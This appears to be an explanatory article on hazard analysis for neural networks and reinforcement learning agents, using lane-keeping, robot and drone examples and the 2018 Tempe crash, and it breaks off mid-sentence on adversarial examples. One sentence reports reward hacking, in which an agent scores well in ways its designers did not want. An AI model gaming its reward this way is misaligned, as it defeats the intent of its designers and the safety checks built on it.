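# Software hazard analysis for unexpected behaviour of neural networks and reinforcement learning agents

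## Hazards, neural networks and reinforcement learning: the basic terms

Software hazard analysis tries to identify, before an accident happens, how software can contribute to a system state that leads to harm. Engineers developed it for aircraft, weapons and medical machines, whose programs people wrote line by line to meet a written specification. Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training. Most of these are neural networks, and some of those networks serve as the decision rule of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to choose successive actions. Nobody writes down a learned component's behaviour, so an analyst has no full specification to compare it with. The component can therefore show unexpected behaviour, which is behaviour in operation that the developers neither anticipated nor saw during validation.

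### Loss, hazard, cause, failure and risk

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels along the upper floor of an office building, past the top of an open staircase. A loss (called an "accident" or "mishap" in many standards) is harm that the people responsible for the system want to prevent. In this example, a loss would be an injury to someone on the stairs or a wrecked robot.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions around it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines it in nearly the same words. For the robot, a hazard might be that it is moving near the top step too fast to stop before the edge. It may still turn along the landing in time, or a closed gate may block the stairs. If it doesn't turn in time, there is no gate, and a person is on the steps below, the same state leads to an injury.

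Some definitions are broader. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American military standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. By that definition, the staircase itself is a hazard, and so is a wet floor. The narrower definition keeps attention on states that the designers can do something about.

A cause is whatever brings the hazard about. NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* lists defects in hardware or software, operator errors, and unexpected inputs or events. A smeared camera lens or an out-of-date floor plan could cause the robot's hazard. For every cause, NASA calls for at least one control, such as the gate, to prevent the hazard, make it less likely or reduce its effect.

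A failure occurs when a component does not meet its requirement, and people often confuse it with a hazard. If the robot's stair sensor dies while the robot sits in its charging dock, a component has failed but nobody is in danger. The more serious case is danger without a failure. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, its computer takes 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, as required on dry floors. It then stops in 1.05 metres. Its sensor detects the edge from 1.2 metres away, also as required, which leaves a margin of 0.15 metres. On a freshly mopped floor the brakes grip half as well and the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop, so it goes over the edge even though every component meets its requirement.

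Risk combines how bad a loss would be with how probable it is. Reducing failures does not always reduce risk, as the textbook chapter *Safety* shows with an example from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and more violently. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thinner walls. In the robot example, a more accurate stair detector is like the thicker walls, and the gate is like the relief valve.

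### How software takes part in an accident

According to NASA's guidebook, "Software, by itself, cannot injure you." It can cause harm only through something else, such as a motor, a valve, a radiation beam, or a person who acts on what a screen shows. If an operator must shut down a machine when it overheats, the program that reads and displays the temperature matters as much to safety as a program that controls the power switch. NASA's current guidance therefore treats software as a possible cause of, or contributor to, a hazard, and never as the hazard itself.

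Software also does not wear out, as a brake pad does when it thins. Given the same inputs and internal state, on sound hardware, a program computes today what it computed last year. If it sends a dangerous command on its thousandth day, it would have sent the same command on its first day under the same conditions, but the input that triggers it had not yet arrived. The guidebook quotes Leveson on this point: "software does not fail – it just does not perform as intended."

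The same holds for a neural network once its developers stop training it, although its mistakes come from training rather than from design, as they do in a conventional program. An agent that keeps learning during use is an exception, because its behaviour changes over time.

Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve sticks from records of past failures. The Department of Defense holds that nobody can estimate software reliability this way, since most software is specific to one application and has no such record. Its standard instead rates software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

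### How conventional software hazard analysis works

Software hazard analysis starts with the system and gets to the code late. In a preliminary hazard analysis, the team gathers what it knows about the design and lists the hazards, their causes and some possible controls. It then traces each hazard to the software functions involved. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a topic in the agency's current online handbook, sorts these into functions that must work and functions that must not work. Its example is the command that unfolds a spacecraft's solar panels, which belongs on both lists because the spacecraft loses power if the command is never sent, and the panels open at the wrong time if it is sent by mistake. The robot's drive command also belongs on both lists, since it must work in the corridor and must not work at the edge of the stairs.

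Deciding how broadly to define a function takes judgement. In the handbook topic's example of a spacecraft that could lose control of its orientation, "maintain attitude control" is too broad because it covers navigation, thrusters and tank pressure. "Operate the pressure relief valve" is too narrow and leads to many near-identical analyses, while "maintain tank pressure" is about right.

Next the team writes safety requirements. The US armed services' joint *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which Alberico, Bozarth, Brown and colleagues first wrote in 1999, distinguishes three kinds. Some require functions that are hazardous but necessary to the system's job; the handbook's example is "Fire the Weapon." Others are general good practice carried over from earlier projects. The rest, such as "stop if a stair edge lies within two metres," address a particular cause found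 in the analysis.

Analysts then verify the program against its requirements. In the forward trace, they find the code that carries out each requirement. In the backward trace, they look for code that serves no requirement, such as debugging routines left in by mistake. For the most critical functions, they also read the code itself, following safety-critical data from routine to routine and checking what happens on each branch of every conditional statement.

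Tracing of this kind can show that components assumed to be independent share a point of failure. In a worked example from NASA, a hazard report relies on three independent sensors to detect that a rocket's nose cone has separated. The analyst follows the wiring and finds that two of the sensors feed the same converter, so one fault could disable both.

| Step | What the step relies on |
|---|---|
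| List the system's hazards | Knowledge of the system and its surroundings |
| Trace hazards to software functions | A description of what each function does and which devices it controls |
| Write safety requirements | The ability to say in words what the software must do in each situation |
| Trace requirements to code and back | A complete written specification, and code divided into parts with separate purposes |
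| Analyse the code | Logic that a person can read and follow |
| Test | A way to tell a right output from a wrong one |

The first two steps apply to a learned component with little change. The later ones are harder to apply, partly for reasons that predate machine learning. The *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* reported that object-oriented design, a common way of building programs out of reusable parts, left safety teams unable to analyse the resulting code or test its units in detail. For systems assembled from existing components, it found that modelling and simulation were often the only options left.

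### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers through many small, similar calculations. In a stair detector, the inputs could be the brightness values of a camera image, and the output a number between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning "edge ahead." Layers of units connect the inputs to the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as passing it on if it is positive and passing on zero otherwise. The weights determine what the network computes.

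Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers collect perhaps fifty thousand images, and people label each one "edge" or "no edge." The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. A training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes a cost, C, which is larger the further the outputs lie from the labels. (Machine-learning texts usually call this number the "loss," which has nothing to do with loss in the safety sense.) It then adjusts each weight, w, by the rule

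w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂C/∂w

In words, the new weight equals the old weight minus eta times the slope of C with respect to w. The slope is the rate at which the cost would rise if that one weight rose slightly, and eta is a small positive number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times, until the cost stops falling. The engineers then measure how often the network makes mistakes on images they kept out of training.

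A trained neural network consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and a file of weights that may number in the millions. An inspector can open both, but can trace the requirement "detect stair edges" only to the entire file, and cannot trace a single weight back to any particular requirement. The program also has hardly any conditional statements to examine. This matters most where software has autonomous control over a hazard that could kill, because the Department of Defense then requires analysis of the code as well as of the requirements, architecture and design.

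The missing specification is the deeper problem. An engineer can write "miss no more than one stair edge in a thousand" and test for it, but no one knows how to write a rule that defines which images show a stair edge. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify the correct functioning of a learned component. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples will get an output between their labels. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

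### Reinforcement learning agents

The stair detector learns from correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent gets none. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts.

Time runs in steps, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent is in a state, s, which describes the situation: the robot's position and speed, say, and how far it is from its destination. The agent takes an action, a, such as "turn left" or "brake." The reward function, a formula the designers write, returns a number, r, the reward for that step. The agent's policy, written π (the Greek letter pi), is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

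J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Read aloud, the formula is "J of pi equals the expected value of r-zero, plus gamma times r-one, plus gamma squared times r-two, plus gamma cubed times r-three, and so on." J is the policy's overall score. E, the expected value, is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π, since both the world and the policy may involve chance. Gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

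An example shows how such a formula affects behaviour. Suppose gamma is 0.9, a delivery earns 10 points, and a fall down the stairs loses 100 points and ends the trip. The safe route takes 30 steps, so its delivery is worth 10 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.42. The short route past the stairs takes 20 steps and is worth about 1.22 if nothing goes wrong. If a fall would come at step 10, the short route has the higher expected score as long as the chance of falling is below roughly 2.2 per cent. An agent trained well on this reward function will therefore accept up to about one fall in 46 trips. Nobody specified this behaviour, but it follows from two point values and a discount factor that each look reasonable alone.

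In training, the agent tries actions, at first mostly at random, and the training program changes the policy's weights so that actions followed by high discounted reward become more likely. Much of this happens in simulators, where a fall does no damage. The reward function is the nearest thing to a specification, but it only scores what happens and does not list the right action for each state. An agent can score well in ways its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. The National Academies credit reinforcement learning with finding highly effective controllers for complex machines, but warn that these controllers may become unstable and crash.

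### A short history

System safety developed as a discipline in American missile and aircraft programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, but it was slow to include software. In January 1995 NIST, the US standards institute, was still urging that standards require software hazard analysis. In the 2000s, engineers checking neural networks meant for aircraft began to adapt hazard analysis to them, and found no risk guidance written for such software. Work on the dangers of reinforcement learning increased in the 2010s, mostly among machine-learning researchers, who studied agents in games and simulators. Meanwhile, safety engineers were extending their own methods. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explained to practitioners how to analyse whole systems as control loops.

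The military standard has changed less. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the 2012 text and that a new edition was under consideration. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for one of its test centres, still used the software categories in the 2012 standard as amended in 2023.

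## Stating the losses and hazards of a system with a learned component

A hazard analysis starts by defining the system's boundary, the losses that matter, the system states that lead to those losses, and the conditions that must hold to keep the system out of those states. Analysts can define these without looking inside the software, so a neural network changes them less than it changes any later step. However, analysts may be tempted to list the network's errors as hazards.

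The main example here is a car with a lane-keeping function. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the car's distance from the painted lines on either side, and a conventional program steers to keep the car between them.

### From the system boundary to the constraints

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, so these belong to the environment. They can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. For the lane-keeping car, the camera, network, steering program and brakes are inside the boundary. The driver's role is too, because the designers decide which warnings the driver gets and when the driver has to take over. Road paint, weather and other traffic are outside.

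The losses come from the people with a stake in the system. The team asks what each of them values and turns every answer into a loss:

- L-1: Death or injury of a person
- L-2: Damage to the car or other property
- L-3: Car does not complete its journey

A loss should not name a component or a cause such as "human error." Leaked data can count as a loss, just as an injury can, which matters for agents that act only through software. The team also records any losses it chose to leave out.

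A well-formed hazard then has to pass three tests. The first two follow from the definition of a hazard: it is a state of the whole system, not of one part or of the surroundings, and it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. The third is that the designers want to prevent it altogether. "Aircraft in flight" fails the third test, since an aircraft has to fly to be of any use. Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as a system, a condition and a link to the losses, and advise combining entries if the list grows beyond about seven to ten. For the car, one entry might be:

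- H-1: Car leaves its lane when no lane change is under way [L-1, L-2, L-3]

People new to hazard analysis often write hazards such as "The network misclassifies a lane marking." This fails the first test because it describes a component. It may also fail the second, since a network that mistakes a solid line for a dashed one can still keep the car in the middle of its lane. The analyst can correct the hazard by asking what the car would do as a result, which leads to H-1. The misclassification belongs later in the analysis, as one possible cause of H-1 alongside a loose camera or a worn steering joint. An analyst who starts from the misclassification will look only for wrong outputs and miss cases where a correct output takes the car out of its lane.

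A second faulty entry is "Car behaves unexpectedly at roadworks." This one does name the whole system, but it doesn't let a reader tell whether the car is in the hazardous state. Leveson and Thomas warn against words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" in a hazard because they leave the dangerous condition undefined. "Unexpectedly" has the same defect because it describes what the developers knew instead of what the car is doing. A usable replacement is "Car enters a part of the road closed to traffic [L-1, L-2]."

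Odd behaviour still deserves attention when the team looks for hazards. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, points out that behaviour harmless to the machine may provoke a dangerous response from a person or another system. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be unharmed but cause the driver behind to swerve into the next lane. The matching hazard would be "Car slows too abruptly for following traffic to stop."

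Each hazard then becomes a constraint. The simplest form inverts the hazard, and a further form states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

- SC-1: Car must stay in its lane unless a lane change is under way [H-1]
- SC-2: If the car leaves its lane when no lane change is under way, then the car or driver must detect this and prevent a collision [H-1]

Neither constraint names a device, because choosing one this early can lead analysts to overlook better solutions. Analysts now write both forms of constraint for advanced AI models too. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. To check this constraint, analysts would first need a way to measure those capabilities.

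*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to a reinforcement learning agent that flies a delivery drone through a forest. It lists three hazards: the drone violates its minimum separation from obstacles, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Its two constraints require the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and, if it comes closer, to detect this and avoid a collision. Both constraints address the first hazard, which leaves the other two without any. The paper also doesn't define "excessive" with a number, so a tester could not tell when the third hazard had begun. Checking that every hazard leads to at least one constraint would have revealed that some were missing.

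Numerical limits on error often have to be added in a later draft, but for lane keeping they can be derived largely from geometry. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) used American standards for lane width and curvature and the permitted size of vehicles to calculate that a passenger car's sideways position must be estimated to within 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives limits of 0.41 and 0.21 metres for lane keeping, after dividing the permitted error equally between the car's live position estimate and its map. According to *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023), a car on a highway can tolerate more error beside the outermost line than beside a line with another lane behind it. The safe error for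 a learned component therefore depends on the road, the neighbouring traffic and the errors of the other parts of the system.

### How right and wrong outputs become hazardous

When the constraints include numbers, an analyst can ask how the network's output might lead the car to break them. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, define a hazard contribution mode as a way in which a learned component's output can bring about a hazardous state. They distinguish four modes, in which the output is either expected or unexpected, and either accurate or "with error." They expect the scheme to fit every kind of learning, including reinforcement learning, but support this with worked examples rather than experiments.

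An output is accurate when it is close enough to a reference, such as the correct label, the true distance or, for a reinforcement learning agent, the action that earns the most reward. Accuracy, meeting the requirement and safety are three separate properties.

An invented case for the lane-keeping car shows how the developers' requirement, the safety threshold and the machine-learning team's definition of accuracy can differ. On the narrowest lane the car may use, a centred car has 0.25 metres between its tyres and the line on each side. The developers assumed that the steering would hold the car within 0.05 metres of its target, so they required the network's distance estimates to be right to within 0.20 metres. Track tests later showed that the steering deviated by up to 0.10 metres in a crosswind. The safety threshold is therefore 0.15 metres, because a larger error in the estimate could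 let a tyre cross the line. The machine-learning team counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 0.05 metres of the truth.

Suppose the network overestimates the distance to the left line, so that the car drives too close to it:

| Error | Accurate (up to 0.05 m) | Safe (up to 0.15 m) | Meets requirement (up to 0.20 m) | Tyre position at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.12 m inside the line |
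| 0.10 m | No | Yes | Yes | 0.05 m inside the line |
| 0.17 m | No | No | Yes | 0.02 m over the line |
| 0.25 m | No | No | No | 0.10 m over the line |

The errors of 0.17 and 0.25 metres both belong to the mode "expected with error," but only the second is a failure. An acceptance test based on the requirement would pass the error of 0.17 metres, and a list of the network's possible failures would omit it. The team has to tighten the requirement to 0.15 metres or improve the steering.

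Training can make the problem worse if it does not account for the safety threshold. A common cost function, the squared error, rises smoothly from 0.0196 to 0.0256 as the error grows from 0.14 to 0.16 metres, with no jump at the point where the car becomes unsafe. Smith and colleagues therefore want the cost function and the training data, as well as the tests, to reflect the threshold.

In their "expected and accurate" mode, the output is right but the car is still in danger, so the table has no row for it. Their example is a removed lane marking that is still visible. Suppose that roadworks shift the lane 0.60 metres to the right. The workers grind off the old lines, leaving pale scars, and paint temporary ones. The training data contained no removed lines, so the network finds the old left line and measures the distance to it with no error. The steering program centres the car in the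 old lane. Its left tyre runs 0.25 metres inside the old line, which puts it 0.35 metres over the temporary one and into the neighbouring lane.

Whether this output counts as accurate depends on the reference. If the people who labelled the images had defined the line now in force as the true one, the same output would have an error of 0.60 metres. The distinction is still useful because it gives the analyst a reason to examine the labels and the task definition when the error statistics look excellent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise says that any AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

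### What "unexpected" means

Smith and colleagues call performance "unexpected" if the developers neither anticipated it nor saw it during validation, the testing of the trained model before release. Unexpected performance may be an output of the component or an effect that appears only in the system as a whole. Performance is expected if, for the inputs that the system requirements cover, the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation.

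By this definition, whether behaviour is unexpected depends on what a particular team knew, not on whether the behaviour is rare or wrong. If validation showed that a detector misses one stair edge in a thousand, the next such miss is expected, however much harm it does. The removed lane marking counts as expected because roadworks are a known contributor to lane departures, even though the developers failed to include them in the training data. For a team that had never thought of roadworks and had never seen such an image in validation, the same output would be unexpected. A team using this definition should therefore keep a dated record of the conditions it considered and the behaviour it saw.

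An output can be accurate and still be unexpected. Smith and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that learned collision avoidance by reinforcement learning. Banking left avoids a collision in many situations, so the agent learns that it earns a high reward. Then an aircraft flown by a human pilot appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The pilot banks right and the agent banks left, and because they face each other, both turn towards the same side. The agent chose the best action according to the reward it learned from, but its developers had not covered this encounter.

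Their example of an unexpected output with error involves a car's pedestrian detector that had good average results in validation. At night, it misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake. The developers knew that the detector would miss some people, but not that it would miss people in this situation.

The two unexpected modes call for different safeguards. Against a known danger, developers can add examples to the training data, penalise the dangerous outcome in the cost or reward function, and test for it. They can't do any of this directly for a situation nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues name insufficient validation and differences between training and operational data as likely reasons for unexpected performance. Better data and broader tests reduce both problems, but for what remains, Smith and colleagues rely mainly on detection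 and recovery while the system runs. A monitor can check for outputs outside the safety bounds, a fail-safe can disconnect the learned component, and comparing its output with that of a second, differently built component can reveal a disagreement.

These safeguards do not all catch the same failures. In the roadworks example, a monitor that checks only whether the reported distance is plausible would receive a steady 0.25 metres and raise no alarm. A second component that follows the traffic ahead might give a different output from the first and expose the problem.

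### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving software, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

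| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stands still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stands still, then moves along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Alternates between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stands still, then moves along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stands still, partly in the car's lane |
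| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The loss was the woman's death. The hazard could be stated as "Car is too close to a person to stop at its present speed." This is a state of the whole car, it leads to a death if the person does not get out of the way, and designers can prevent it. The car entered this state a little over two seconds before impact, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds and the software's braking limits. That was about one second before the software detected an emergency.

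The component error was that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a car should not hit a bicycle or an unknown object either. Two design decisions made the error dangerous. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The designers also had not programmed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

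Uber had also built in a braking delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real or to let the operator take over. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact, although a constraint of the "if the hazard occurs" kind would have required it to.

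The delay was not the main reason for the crash, however. When it began, the car was a little over 20 metres from the woman, and the software limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking at once would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, or to about 25 with the higher build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The better opportunity to act came in the 4.4 seconds before the delay, when the software was already tracking her.

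The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

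The situation was familiar to Uber, although the software's full sequence of classifications may have been unexpected. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. The NTSB therefore treats the danger as an anticipated risk that Uber did not manage adequately. As with the removed lane marking, the organisation knew about the condition but the design did not account for it. The crash was also preventable, since Uber changed the software after the crash to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere, and in the company's simulation the revised version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

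The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB listed inadequate safety risk assessment procedures first among Uber's contributing factors. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. About five months before the crash, the group cut the crew from two operators to one, after a new tablet simplified the second operator's note-taking.

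These three decisions were meant, respectively, to reduce false alarms, avoid radar interference, and put more cars on the road with the same staff. Together they left a single operator's attention as the main protection for a pedestrian whose path the software failed to predict. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the software alone would have treated the operator and Volvo's brakes as part of the environment. If the boundary had included both, a reviewer could have seen that all three decisions affected the same hazard and that each removed a protection the others relied on.

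## Why neural networks give unexpected outputs

In the lane-keeping car, a wrong distance estimate is one possible cause of leaving the lane. To find such causes in advance, an analyst has to know how a network that did well in validation can still give unexpected outputs. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, expect a learned system to do worse in use than in the laboratory because training data never cover every situation. This can happen in several ways, and the analyst can ask a different question about the design for each.

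### Distribution shift

Training fits a neural network's weights to the mix of situations in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the mix of situations in which the network is used. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) describes how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given a particular input.

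In a covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A painted line should still be labelled as a line at night, but it looks different from the lines in the training images. The shift may also come from inside the system, for example when a camera starts to blur or a software module assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

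*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines prior shift as a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose one training image in 100 shows a temporary lane line and the rest show permanent ones. The car's camera then records an unclear image that a temporary line is 20 times as likely to produce as a permanent one. A network fitted to the training mix gives "temporary" a probability of 20 / (20 + 99), or 17 per cent. At roadworks where half the lines are temporary, the correct probability is 20 / (20 + 1), or 95 per cent.

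In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input needs a different label. This would happen if a road authority changed the meaning of yellow lines from permanent lanes to temporary ones. The images would not change, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images could not detect the shift.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured the effect of such changes on ten robot models. Each model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The researchers ran the models on simulated tasks, such as picking up a named grocery item, and then changed one condition at a time. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) put a newer model, w²VLA, through the same tests. The table gives success rates in per cent for w²VLA and two of the earlier models:

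| Condition | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.2 | 97.1 | 88.6 |
| Lighting changed | 79.6 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| Image noise added | 79.4 | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| Camera moved | 15.8 | 59.7 | 9.8 |

The newer model is nearly immune to changes in lighting, but it fails when the camera moves. In the earlier tests, starting the arm in a different pose also cut π0's success to 6.6 per cent. Across six open robot models, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found average success of 58 per cent under camera changes and 60 per cent under changes to the robot. Its explanation is that lighting changes only how things look, whereas moving the camera changes how positions in the image relate to positions the arm must reach. For robots like these, refitting a camera at a slightly different angle may cause more trouble than changing the lamps.

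For each input, the analyst should ask what could differ between training and use, including after maintenance, and whether the training data include examples of that difference. The analyst should also ask whether the correct output could change while the inputs stay the same.

### Features that only happened to predict the label

Training reduces the loss using any pattern in the data that helps. If every road in the lane-keeping data has a guardrail at a fixed distance from the painted line, the network can learn to locate the guardrail instead of the line. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites an early medical case in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones.

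Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately trained π0 to rely on a shortcut. They fine-tuned it on two sets of demonstrations with a real robot arm, one showing a first task from camera position A and the other showing a second task from position B. When they asked for the second task from position A, the arm carried out the first. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time in such swapped combinations. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, so that the camera position was no longer enough to identify the task. Success rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut behaviour disappeared.

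They also derived how strongly camera position and task go together when two equally large batches have neither in common:

strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of positions and tasks within the batches, measured in bits. With one position and one task per batch, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the position predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each batch, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The formula assumes that positions and tasks vary independently within each batch.

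An ordinary test set often contains the same coincidence as the training set, so a model that relies on the shortcut still scores well. Poh, Rösch and Stiller found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for driving models, lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided the recordings again so that training and test areas did not overlap, and trained each model once on the old division and once on the new. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training, although the version trained on the old division had often seen the same places on other drives.

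The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, without the advantage of having trained on places that appeared in the test. A baseline model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points at places a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models also drew roads that no camera could see.

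Earlier researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in scores on a test with partly computer-generated scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with recorded scenes, two models' scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. Memorizing places therefore inflates scores on recorded drives, but its effect on generated scenes is still disputed.

Blanking out an input the network should need is an easy way to look for shortcuts. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep fetching the original object. A tester who had only reworded the instructions would have seen a small drop in success and concluded that the model understood language well.

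For each label or action, the analyst should ask what else regularly accompanied it in the training data, and in which situations one would occur without the other. The test data need to include those situations.

### Underspecification

Suppose the lane-keeping network in effect combines two clues:

estimate = w × (distance judged from the line) + (1 − w) × (distance judged from the guardrail)

The two distances agree on every training road, so any value of w between 0 and 1 gives the same training loss and the same test score. Roadworks then shift the line by 0.60 metres but leave the guardrail where it was, which causes an error of (1 − w) × 0.60 metres. If w is 0.9, the error is 0.06 metres, well within the car's safety threshold of 0.15 metres, but if w is 0.5, the error is 0.30 metres, twice the threshold. The training data doesn't determine w, so its value depends partly on the network's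 random initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data. If the guardrail had predicted the label better than the line did, every retrained network would tend to have the same defect. When training is underspecified, however, some retrained networks may be safe while others are dangerous.

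In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

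*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports a larger difference in behaviour on a real robot. The study trained several models to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of one model, SmolVLA, learned from the same 200 demonstrations, and their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1 per cent. In ten trials each, the four copies moved the arm from its rest position 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. Failure to start was the most common fault in the whole study, and testing on held-out demonstrations could not have revealed it, because the human demonstrator always moved the arm.

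Each copy had only ten trials, and copies of another model in the study differed no more than chance would explain. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) also found less variation. It trained two robot models five times each, and their average success under the *LIBERO-Plus* changes had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 1.5 points. However, an average over many tasks and conditions can hide large differences in one of them. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for pixelation but only 0.3 for changed brightness.

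An analyst should ask whether the team has trained several copies of the network and compared them separately under each condition that matters to a hazard. Test results apply only to the specific weights tested. If the developers retrain the network, even on the same data, the result is a new component, and the old tests do not show that it is safe.

### Sensitivity to small input changes

A network can also go wrong on an input that looks almost identical to one it handles correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how with the simplest possible model, a weighted sum. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a small image, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.1, ignoring their signs. Someone raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel that has a negative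 weight by 0.01. Every one of these changes pushes the output the same way:

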